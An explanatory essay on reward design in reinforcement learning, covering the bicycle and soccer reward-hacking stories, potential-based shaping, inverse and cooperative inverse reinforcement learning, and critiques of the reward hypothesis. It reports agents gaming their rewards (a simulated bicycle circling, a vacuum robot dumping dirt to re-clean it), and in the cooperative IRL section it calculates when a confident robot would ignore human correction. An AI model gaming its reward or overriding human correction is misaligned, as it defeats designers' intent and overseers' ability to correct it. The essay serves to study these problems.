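Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, simulated a bicycle that had to stay upright and ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. One neural network learned to balance and another learned to steer toward the goal. The learning rule was Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

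Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action. The λ refers to eligibility traces, as in TD(λ). Randløv and Alstrøm considered the agent to have learned to balance once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

Like the pole balancers, an untrained cyclist gets plenty of feedback by falling, but it is very unlikely to reach a point a kilometre away by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding toward the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise the agent for riding away from the goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

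A circle with a radius of 20 metres is 40 metres across, so each lap brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then takes it back again. If the bonus was proportional to the distance gained, 25 laps would earn as much as riding all the way to the goal. With a radius of 50 metres, ten laps would be enough. The agent could then keep circling to earn more.

Penalising the agent for time does not necessarily solve this. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward is then worth +2 and a step back −1. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back gains 1 point each round trip, so it has no reason to finish.

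Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the circling on the one-sided reward for progress. Course slides from Brown University (2024) instead attribute it to a bonus for balancing, which adds up until it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and to the risk of falling while turning toward the goal. A balancing bonus could have this effect. If each second upright earned 1 point and the goal earned 100 but ended the ride, an agent that could balance for longer than 100 seconds would do better to stay away from the goal.

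Their diagnosis suggests penalising the agent for riding away as well, which is an obvious fix. They report that their agent later learned to balance and reach the goal together, though it may not have ridden very well. Cook, in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that an earlier reinforcement learner, apparently theirs, needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

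### The soccer player

In the soccer story, a simulated player gets a reward for scoring and a bonus for getting the ball. According to Brown University's slides, the player "vibrates", touching the ball over and over without ever trying to score. If, for example, a goal earned 1 point and a touch earned 0.1, a player that touched the ball ten times a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every second.

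People usually tell this story about David Andre and Astro Teller, but their published paper does not report it. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a team of eleven players evolved by genetic programming for RoboCup-98, a robot soccer competition with a league for simulated teams. Each player's program ran every 100 milliseconds and chose whether to turn, run or kick. Genetic programming differs from temporal-difference learning but raises the same question of what to reward. Andre and Teller's scoring system would have prevented the vibrating.

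Andre and Teller wanted the team to develop its own style of play, so they would ideally have judged it only on goals and wins. They decided that learning from these alone was nearly impossible, because a team that starts with random programs hardly ever scores. So they also gave each player credit for several other things, listed here from least to most important. Lower scores are better.

| What the score measured | Contribution to the score |
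|---|---|
| Getting closer to the ball | 0 to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball when possible | 0 to 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball away from its own half | 0 to 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | 0 if it did, 1 if not |
| Goals by the team | −1 each, down to −10 |
| Result of the game | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

Andre and Teller intended each item to outweigh all the earlier ones together. Lower totals are better. Suppose a player moves about but gets the worst possible score on the first three items, and its team wins 1–0. Its total is 10 − 1 + 0.111 = 9.111. A player with perfect scores on those items whose team draws 0–0 gets 30, which is much worse. Repeated kicks cannot change this, because the credit for kicking is capped. A kick also earns credit only if the ball rolls out of kicking range, so a player that tapped the ball and kept it at its feet would gain nothing.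 Andre and Teller do not say whether they added that condition after seeing a player do this.

The ordering is slightly less strict when applied to averages over many games. Winning a game instead of drawing it improves the score by 20 points, not counting goals. A perfect record on the first three items is worth 0.111 points, the same as raising the chance of winning instead of drawing by about half a percentage point. A team could therefore trade a very small part of its chance of winning for better scores on these items. Andre and Teller were probably right that this made no appreciable difference in practice.

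They also arranged the opponents by difficulty. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It then played stationary opponents that only kicked the ball upfield, followed by the 1997 champions from Humboldt University. Only teams that scored in all three tests played one another. The first generation also started with simple subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it. These had taken about two hours to write, and evolution could change them.

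The team finished "in the middle of the pack" at RoboCup-98, according to the abstract of *Evolving Team Darwin United*. This is a respectable result for a method other researchers had called futile, but the subroutines and the sequence of opponents also helped, so it doesn't show how much the graded score contributed.

### Potential-based shaping

Andre and Teller's method works when a program receives one score at the end of a game, but a bicycle learner receives rewards at every step. A designer can't easily cap the total reward for progress unless the learner also keeps track of how much it has already collected. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a simpler solution in 1999.

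They assigned each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the best policies with this extra reward are exactly the best policies without it.

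Suppose γ = 1 and a bicycle rides a loop through four positions. A is 10 metres from the goal, B is 9, C is 8 and D is 9. The naive bonus is 1 point for each metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal and nothing for riding away.

| Step | Naive bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | −9 + 10 = +1 |
| B to C | +1 | −8 + 9 = +1 |
| C to D | 0 | −9 + 8 = −1 |
| D to A | 0 | −10 + 9 = −1 |
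| Whole lap | +2 | 0 |

An agent that circles back to its starting point gains 2 points a lap under the naive bonus and nothing under the potential-based reward. Both give the same reward for progress, so the agent still gets feedback long before it reaches the goal.

The size of the penalty matters. If the agent lost only half a point for each metre it moved away from the goal, it would still gain 1 point a lap. If it lost 2 points a metre, it would lose 2 points a lap, which would stop the circling but also make a sensible detour look worse than it is. In Klassen's forward-and-back example, the potential-based reward adds 3 points for the forward step and subtracts 3 for the backward one. The agent then loses 2 points over the two steps, the same as with no bonus.

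### The telescoping proof

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a route. Suppose the agent goes from A through B and C to D. With discounting, its extra rewards are

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(D) − Φ(C)]

The two terms in Φ(B) cancel, and so do the two in Φ(C). What remains is γ³Φ(D) − Φ(A). Sums that collapse like this are called telescoping. However many steps the agent takes, only the two ends of the route matter:

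total extra reward after n steps = γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks toward zero as the agent continues, so the total approaches −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep their order. This also holds in environments with chance events, because the terms cancel in every possible run and therefore in the average.

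When γ is below 1, the extra rewards for a single lap can still have a positive total. With γ = 0.9, the discounted extra rewards for the first lap of the loop above add up to 10 − 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 3.44. Circling is still not the better choice, because the total over endless laps only approaches 10, and an agent that rides from A straight to the goal, where Φ is 0, also collects 10 in extra rewards.

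Klassen gives the proof in another form. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values, Q∗(s, a), turns it into the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward. The new values are therefore

new Q∗(s, a) = old Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

If steering left is worth 7, steering right is worth 9 and the potential is 5, the new values are 2 and 4, so right is still better by 2. The same subtraction applies to the values under any fixed policy, so a near-optimal policy remains near-optimal. This matters because learners seldom find the exact optimum.

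### The conditions

The potential must depend only on the state, and the formula must use the same γ as the agent's return. If the designer leaves out γ and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to an agent that discounts later rewards, the terms no longer cancel.

When γ = 1, the task must also have an end state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives no more rewards. Every policy must eventually reach that state, and that state's potential must be 0. A bicycle that circles forever breaks the requirement to reach the end state, although its extra reward is still 0 for each lap. Under the naive bonus with γ = 1, there may be no best policy, because the agent can always gain 2 more points by riding another lap before it finishes.

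If a fall also ends the ride, the condition on the end state oddly gives the agent an extra reward for falling. Suppose the agent starts at A and falls at C, where the potential is −8. It gets +1 and +1 for the ride, then 0 − (−8) = +8 for the fall, for a total of +10. An agent that reaches the goal also gets +10 in extra rewards. Removing the +8, which looks like a prize for falling, would make the extra rewards favour reaching the goal, and that would change the task. Any penalty for falling should be part of the original reward.

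For any extra reward that does not come from a potential, there is some environment and some original reward for which it changes the best policy. A designer who doesn't know how the environment responds and what the original reward is can therefore safely add only rewards that come from a potential. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks. For example, a bonus for touching the ball may do no harm if the ball leaves the field after one touch.

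The result also extends to the Markov games that Littman studied. Adding potential-based rewards for the players leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

### A hint about value

The theorem makes shaping safe, but shaping helps only if the designer chooses a good potential. The ideal choice for Φ(s) would be the value of s under the best policy. Every state would then have a value of 0 under the shaped reward, and the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would not need the learner, so Ng and his colleagues used rough estimates.

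One of their tests was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 point for each step. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one, so it got about 0.8 squares closer each time it tried to move toward the goal. They therefore set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. They compared this potential with another half as large and with no shaping.

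In a second test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of subgoals already reached and t an estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip, one potential they used was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. This rewards subgoals, but the state records which flags the agent has collected, so it cannot collect the same flag again for more reward. Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

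Since a good potential is an estimate of value, a designer could also give it to the learner directly. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the extra rewards. Suppose one learner starts with all its Q-values at 0 and moves from a state with potential −10 to one with potential −9. With γ = 1 and no ordinary reward, its extra reward is +1, so its error is +1. A second learner makes the same move with no extra reward, but starts with Q-values of −10 and −9 in these states. Its error is 0 + (−9) − (−10) = +1. The two learners behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

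This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to win into the initial value function. The internal signal of the 1983 pole balancer, r + γp(t) − p(t−1), also has the form of an ordinary reward plus a potential-based one. However, the critic learned its predictions p during training, while Ng and his colleagues fixed the potential in advance.

However, designers have not always used the safe form. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) observed that work on robots had mostly relied on direct bonuses. These can speed up learning considerably when well tuned, but they can also conflict with the desired behaviour. A potential needs some tuning too, because its scale and starting level affect how quickly the agent learns.

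Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for each piece of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. This happens even without an added bonus for progress, because the designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded cleaning. Shaping would only help the robot learn this policy sooner.

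### Inverse reinforcement learning

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a policy and tries to find the reward that the policy maximises. According to LessWrong's summary, one of his reasons was that the rewards of people and animals are not directly visible, so scientists might recover them from behaviour. A machine that learns a task by watching someone could also benefit from knowing what the person is trying to achieve. For example, a driver's aims still apply in different traffic, where the exact movements from one trip are of little use.

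Formally, the program knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and γ. It also knows the observed policy, and it looks for a reward R(s) for each state that makes that policy optimal. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation, the observed action a₁ in each state must satisfy

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other action a

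where V is the value function of the observed policy. In words, the chosen action must lead to states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those the other actions lead to. The reward in the current state does not appear because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

For example, suppose an observer watches a cat that can be indoors or in the garden. Each minute it can stay where it is or cross to the other place. Whenever it is indoors it goes out, and once in the garden it stays there. If γ is 0.9, the values under this policy are

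V(garden) = R(garden) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 R(garden)

V(indoors) = R(indoors) + 9 R(garden)

Going out and staying out are the best choices if V(garden) is at least as large as V(indoors), which is true whenever R(garden) is at least as large as R(indoors). Rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for indoors fit the cat's behaviour, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and −1.

Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, as does any reward that is equal in all states. These rewards would fit equally well if the cat had stayed indoors or run in and out all day, because they make no action better than another, so every policy is optimal. A program that looks only for a reward consistent with the behaviour can therefore return one that doesn't explain it.

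### Choosing a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, regarded this ambiguity as the main difficulty and proposed some heuristics for dealing with it. They looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. For the cat, the difference V(garden) − V(indoors) works out at R(garden) − R(indoors). Added up over the two states, the margin is

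2 × [R(garden) − R(indoors)]

A reward of 0 everywhere has a margin of 0, so any reward that favours the garden is better. But doubling the rewards also doubles the margin, so the margin has no maximum unless the designer limits the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and +1, the program assigns +1 to the garden and −1 to indoors.

Brown University's slides also include a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, where λ is a number the designer chooses, unrelated to the λ in TD learning. The penalty favours simple explanations in which only a few states have a reward. In the cat example, each point of reward adds 2 to the margin and λ to the penalty. With λ = 1, the best answer is still +1 and −1. With λ = 3, the penalty outweighs the margin, and the best answer is again 0 everywhere.

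The limits, the margin and the penalty are all linear except for the absolute value of a reward, which a standard trick makes linear. Ng and Russell could therefore find the answer by linear programming, which Littman's minimax-Q had used to find random policies. But choosing the largest margin is just a convenient way to pick one answer, and it gives no evidence about what the cat prefers. The cat may prefer the garden only slightly, even though the chosen reward makes being indoors as bad as being outside is good.

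Ng and Russell gave three algorithms. The first handles a known policy over a finite list of states. The second replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features, so it can handle infinitely many states. The third needs only a sample of observed behaviour. Having only a sample is more common in practice, especially with data from people, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Brown University's slides call the original algorithm not very practical, though an important first step.

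By the shaping theorem, adding potential-based rewards to an agent's ordinary ones doesn't change its best policies. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer therefore cannot tell whether it receives the extra rewards, however long they watch it in the same task. This doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do in that task, but it does matter for finding out what its reward is.

People also make mistakes, which the simple version of the method treats as evidence of what they want. If a chess beginner leaves a queen where the opponent can take it, a program that assumes perfect play has to conclude that the beginner meant to lose it. *IRL in General Environments*, a proposal on an online forum, points out that a difficulty arises even earlier, because most algorithms start from a tidy record of states and actions, and their designers often don't explain how a machine would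 get such a record from raw observations of a person.

### Machines uncertain of their objective

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made the observed person a participant. In their game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn. Russell, one of the paper's authors, has argued more generally that machines should be uncertain of their objective, because this gives them a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +5 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = +0.5 on average. Letting the person stop a bad plan is worth 0.7 × 5 = +3.5, provided the person always knows which plans are bad. The main objection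 is that the robot has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more certain, even if it is certain of the wrong thing. If it puts the chance of a good plan at 99.9%, going ahead is worth about 4.99. If it also believes that the person makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, letting the person decide is worth only about 4.95, so by its own estimate the robot should ignore the person. Later work has studied how much of this uncertainty can be removed by learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to describe all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies in a given task unchanged. It cites evidence that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity, and it provides a framework for explaining why combining different kinds of data can do the same.

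## The reward hypothesis: can every goal be written as a reward?

Anyone who writes a program to infer a person's reward from their behaviour assumes that some reward matches what the person wants. Reinforcement learning has long relied on a similar assumption. In 1992 Sutton defined the field as learning to maximise a scalar reward, and the 1998 textbook's advice on writing rewards assumed that a suitable one existed. Both concerned the problems that the field had chosen to study. In 2004 Sutton published a broader claim on a web page, the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

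Littman lectured on the hypothesis in 2017, and Sutton and Barto included it in the 2018 edition of their textbook. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Littman, began a systematic study of the hypothesis and found tasks that no ordinary reward can express.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "well thought of" means. It could mean only that some reward makes the desired behaviour the best policy, or it could mean something stronger, that rewards can represent someone's preferences over everything an agent might do. Sutton and three colleagues later made the separate, bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

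### A reward for copying

If a task is just a policy that the designer wants the agent to follow, the hypothesis is easy to prove. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it optimal. The designer can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that always copies the policy gets a total discounted reward of 10, and one that departs from it only on the first step gets 9.

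If a chess program is rewarded for playing exactly as the world champion would, its best policy is to play like the champion. But a designer who could calculate that reward would already have a program that plays like the champion.

Even this result does not cover policies that need randomness. If tossing a coin between two actions is optimal in an MDP, then always taking either one is optimal too, so no reward can make tossing the coin the only optimal policy.

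Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies an agent might learn, because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. An agent that walks into the fire and one that never moves both fail to reach the goal, but the designer probably doesn't consider them equally bad.

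### Lotteries over the result of a game

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles can be represented by numbers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from their four conditions, or axioms. These can be illustrated with a player facing a win, a draw or a loss.

Completeness requires the player to prefer one of any two gambles or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, so a player who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss must prefer a win to a loss. Continuity requires that there be some chance of winning at which the player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble on winning or losing.

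The fourth axiom, independence, is less obvious. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who prefers an apple to a banana and has to choose between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Both coins give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. Independence requires the person to choose the coin that gives the apple, whatever the chance of heads is.

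If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, and only then, it is possible to give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose the player's break-even point is a 70% chance of winning. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a draw is worth 0.7. A gamble with a 60% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 10% of a loss is then worth

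0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81

so the player prefers it to a certain draw. The scale is arbitrary. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.4 and a loss −1, the gamble is worth 0.62 and the player still prefers it.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a sentence and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Different sets of rewards can also have the same meaning. For example, potential-based shaping changes the rewards but leaves the best policies unchanged.

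### The added condition on time

Utilities belong to complete outcomes, while rewards arrive one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues point out an easy way to turn utilities into rewards, by giving each new experience a reward equal to the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true.

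Such a reward can depend on the agent's entire past, but reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. For example, if a first slice of cake adds 5 to utility and a second adds only 1, the reward for a slice depends on whether the agent has already had one.

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It concerns what happens when the same experience t comes before two different futures, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

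u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, putting t first must reduce the difference from 6 to 3, whatever t itself is worth. An experience can make the agent care less about which future follows, but by the same proportion for every pair of futures.

The cake example breaks this rule. After one slice, the advantage of cake over nothing falls from 5 to 1, so γ would have to be 0.2. But the advantage of coffee over nothing may not change, which would require γ to be 1.

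Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is any history that follows t. This is the usual formula for the return, except that the discount factor can vary from one experience to another. The preferences themselves determine the discount factor, so the designer is not free to choose it for convenience.

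The proof assumes that the goals in the hypothesis are preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, its histories are always preferable. Under those assumptions, designers can use the theorem to see exactly what they accept when they write down a reward. They still need other ways to check whether their own goals satisfy the axioms, and to find out what they want in enough detail to calculate the rewards.

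Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found that people often choose in ways that violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is separate from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is a good answer when people would recognise their choices as mistakes, but not when they would still endorse those choices after careful thought.

### Two rooms and two buttons

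Abel and colleagues found a simple task that no Markov reward can express. In one version, an agent alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions, and presses a left or right button in each. The designer wants it to press left in one room and right in the other, but doesn't mind which button it presses in which room.

Let x be the total discounted reward from the first room and y the total from the second. Each depends only on the button the agent presses in that room.

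| Policy | Wanted? | Return | Return if x(left) = y(right) = 1 and the others are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | x(left) + y(right) | 2 |
| Right, then left | Yes | x(right) + y(left) | 0 |
| Left, then left | No | x(left) + y(left) | 1 |
| Right, then right | No | x(right) + y(right) | 1 |

The returns of the two wanted policies contain the same four terms as those of the two unwanted ones, so both pairs have the same total. The wanted policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unwanted ones. If the wanted policies have equal returns and no policy has a higher return, the unwanted policies must have that same return too. Changing the discount factor doesn't help. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do, has the same problem.

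To test how often such tasks arise, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets in each condition. In nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But human goals are not random sets of policies, so the experiment does not show how often a designer would meet the problem.

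The usual reply is to enlarge the state so that it records which button the agent pressed in the first room. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the other button in the second. Abel and several colleagues published a general construction of this kind in 2022. In Bowling's terms, the original task violates the condition on time, because pressing left in one room reverses the agent's preference in the next.

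An agent that has to remember one button choice needs two versions of each state, but one that has to remember ten such choices separately needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A table-based learner has to learn a value for every version.

Abel and colleagues also describe a preference about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can express this preference, because two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption. The assumption seems reasonable in a fixed environment, but a designer might well care what a robot would do if an accident put it somewhere unexpected.

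A reward that expresses a goal in one environment may not express it in another. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". If a robot works in a building the designer knows, the designer can penalise it for entering rooms from which it couldn't get back. But no single reward based on states and actions expresses the instruction in every possible building, because the same room may have an exit in one and not in another.

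The 2022 paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False* presented such instructions as counterexamples to the hypothesis, along with tasks that involve several objectives or risk aversion. Its proofs refute a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the reward must use the existing states and rank all policies correctly. A defender who allows richer states can accept many of the proofs and still keep the hypothesis.

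### Several objectives

Most goals outside games have more than one measure of success. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to limit travel time, energy use and harm to people and property. A designer can give each objective a weight and add up the results, but Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can express no other kind of combination if the states stay the same.

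To see why this is a limitation, suppose a taxi has three routes with the following scores for speed and comfort.

| Route | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Back roads | 0 | 10 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the motorway scores 10w and the back roads score 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while the ring road always scores 4, so the ring road never has the highest score. Yet it is the best choice for a passenger who judges a ride by the lower of its speed and comfort scores.

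Enlarging the state solves this problem. The program can keep both scores until the end of the ride and then give the agent the lower one as its reward, which is 4 for the ring road and 0 for the others. This works because the passenger's goal applies to each ride separately.

Extra memory does not help with goals that concern averages over many rides. Suppose a company wants its taxis to earn as much as possible, provided their average safety score is at least 0. Careful driving earns 5 and scores 0 for safety, while fast driving earns 10 and scores −1. The company prefers careful driving because fast driving breaks the rule. Now suppose that, in either case, half the rides are on a very safe route that earns nothing and scores +1. Careful driving on the other half gives average earnings of 2.5 and a safety score of 0.5. Fast driving gives earnings of 5 and a safety score of 0, so the company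 now prefers it because it satisfies the rule and earns more. Mixing both options with the same third one has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that goals of this kind do not fit their definition of a goal. The theorem then still holds, but the hypothesis covers less than Sutton's "all". *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion. It accepts that having several drives is not a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record how their importance changes. But it argues that living things often have goals that are minimum requirements, such as having enough food, and that these can violate independence in the same way as the taxi company's rule.

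Strict priorities violate continuity instead. A company that puts safety absolutely first prefers a fast safe ride to a slow safe one, and a slow safe ride to a crash. Continuity requires that at some probability of a crash, the company finds the fast ride as good as the slow safe one. No such probability exists, because the company prefers the fast ride only when it carries no risk of a crash, and any risk at all makes it worse than the slow one.

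A large penalty can often imitate a strict priority if the designer knows the most that everything else could add up to. Shannon's chess formula gave the king 200 points, while the rest of a side's pieces at the start of the game total 39. A designer who doesn't know the limits can't be sure that any penalty is large enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers axioms for agents with strictly ranked objectives, instead of combining those objectives into one number.

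Vamplew and colleagues also see a practical advantage in keeping objectives separate. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when their importance changes, whereas one that has seen only the total has to learn again. TD-Gammon used a simple form of this separation, learning about four outcomes individually and then combining them with fixed weights.

### Risk

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average, but a cautious person might prefer the certain 5. Economists usually represent caution by applying a curved function to the total reward. If that function is the square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √11, or about 1.66.

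Skalse and Abate proved that rewriting the reward for each step cannot achieve the same effect when γ is at least 0.5, if the new reward has to give the right result for every possible sequence of states and actions. Such a rewrite can only rescale the return or shift it by a constant. A cautious agent's best choice may depend on how much it has already earned, and the current state may not contain that information.

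A defender can again add the missing information to the state. If the state includes the running total, the reward at each step can be the increase in the total's square root. When the total rises from 4 to 9, the reward is √9 − √4 = 1. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a running total to the state, which allows goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

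*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses the Allais paradox as an example of a kind of caution that this doesn't cover. In a standard version, a person first chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second.

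Both options include an 89% chance of $1 million in the first case and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Everything else is the same, so independence requires the person to choose the same way both times. No set of utilities for the amounts of money fits the common pattern, with or without a memory of past winnings.

One reply is that these people are making a mistake. Another is that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than ordinary bad luck, so it should count as a different outcome with its own utility. The second reply preserves the axiom, but if the designer may add any feeling to the description of an outcome, almost any choice can be made to fit and the hypothesis rules out very little.

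### Goods without a common scale

Completeness is also open to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has discussed whether some values, such as happiness and justice, can be compared. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever offered an extra $100 a year, but the extra $100 may not settle the choice for someone who can't compare a career in medicine with one in music.

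A person who has to choose between two careers may pick one without thinking it better, though a defender of the hypothesis can answer that an agent has to do something and that whatever it does amounts to a ranking. A designer who must supply a reward anyway will set an exchange rate between happiness and justice that nobody had agreed on. Abel and his co-authors don't reject the hypothesis for this reason, but they recommend that designers learn what the axioms rule out and consider other ways of describing goals.

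Abel and Ho list eleven ways to specify a goal, including logical formulas, strict priorities and targets that only have to be good enough, and rate eight of them as able to express more than Markov rewards. But dynamic programming works well with Markov rewards, which helps explain why researchers have kept using them.

### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

Sutton's hypothesis is about describing goals. Bowling and colleagues note that, combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, it would imply that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building artificial intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, made the related proposal that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence.

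Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and his co-authors argue that one simple goal can explain several abilities. In their example, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the nuts it has buried, and social intelligence to mislead rivals about where those nuts are. They also suggest that an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, persuade people to help it and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company.

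This claim is independent of the reward hypothesis. The pebble collector could become very intelligent even if some other goals had no suitable reward, and a reward could express a goal perfectly even if no agent could learn to maximise it.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce learning and imitation. They are more doubtful about social intelligence, which often involves balancing what an agent wants now against the trust it will need later. They also think the pebble collector would be dangerous, and compare it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) goes further and disputes that maximising reward explains knowledge, perception, language or even learning.

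McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides, calls the paper of the same name a thought experiment and notes that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough for its claim to hold. The slides also suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, which leaves open whether a goal has to be a single number. They cite Abel and colleagues for the claim that finding the right reward can be "surprisingly easy". But the algorithm in that study needs a full model of the environment and a list of the policies the designer would accept, and someone with both would already know how the agent should behave.

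### Games and agreed scores

The McGill slides use AlphaGo as evidence for a single goal. Earlier Go researchers had treated recognising shapes, reading out tactics and playing endgames as separate problems, while AlphaGo combined them all to win. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a board game like Go may have one clearly defined objective.

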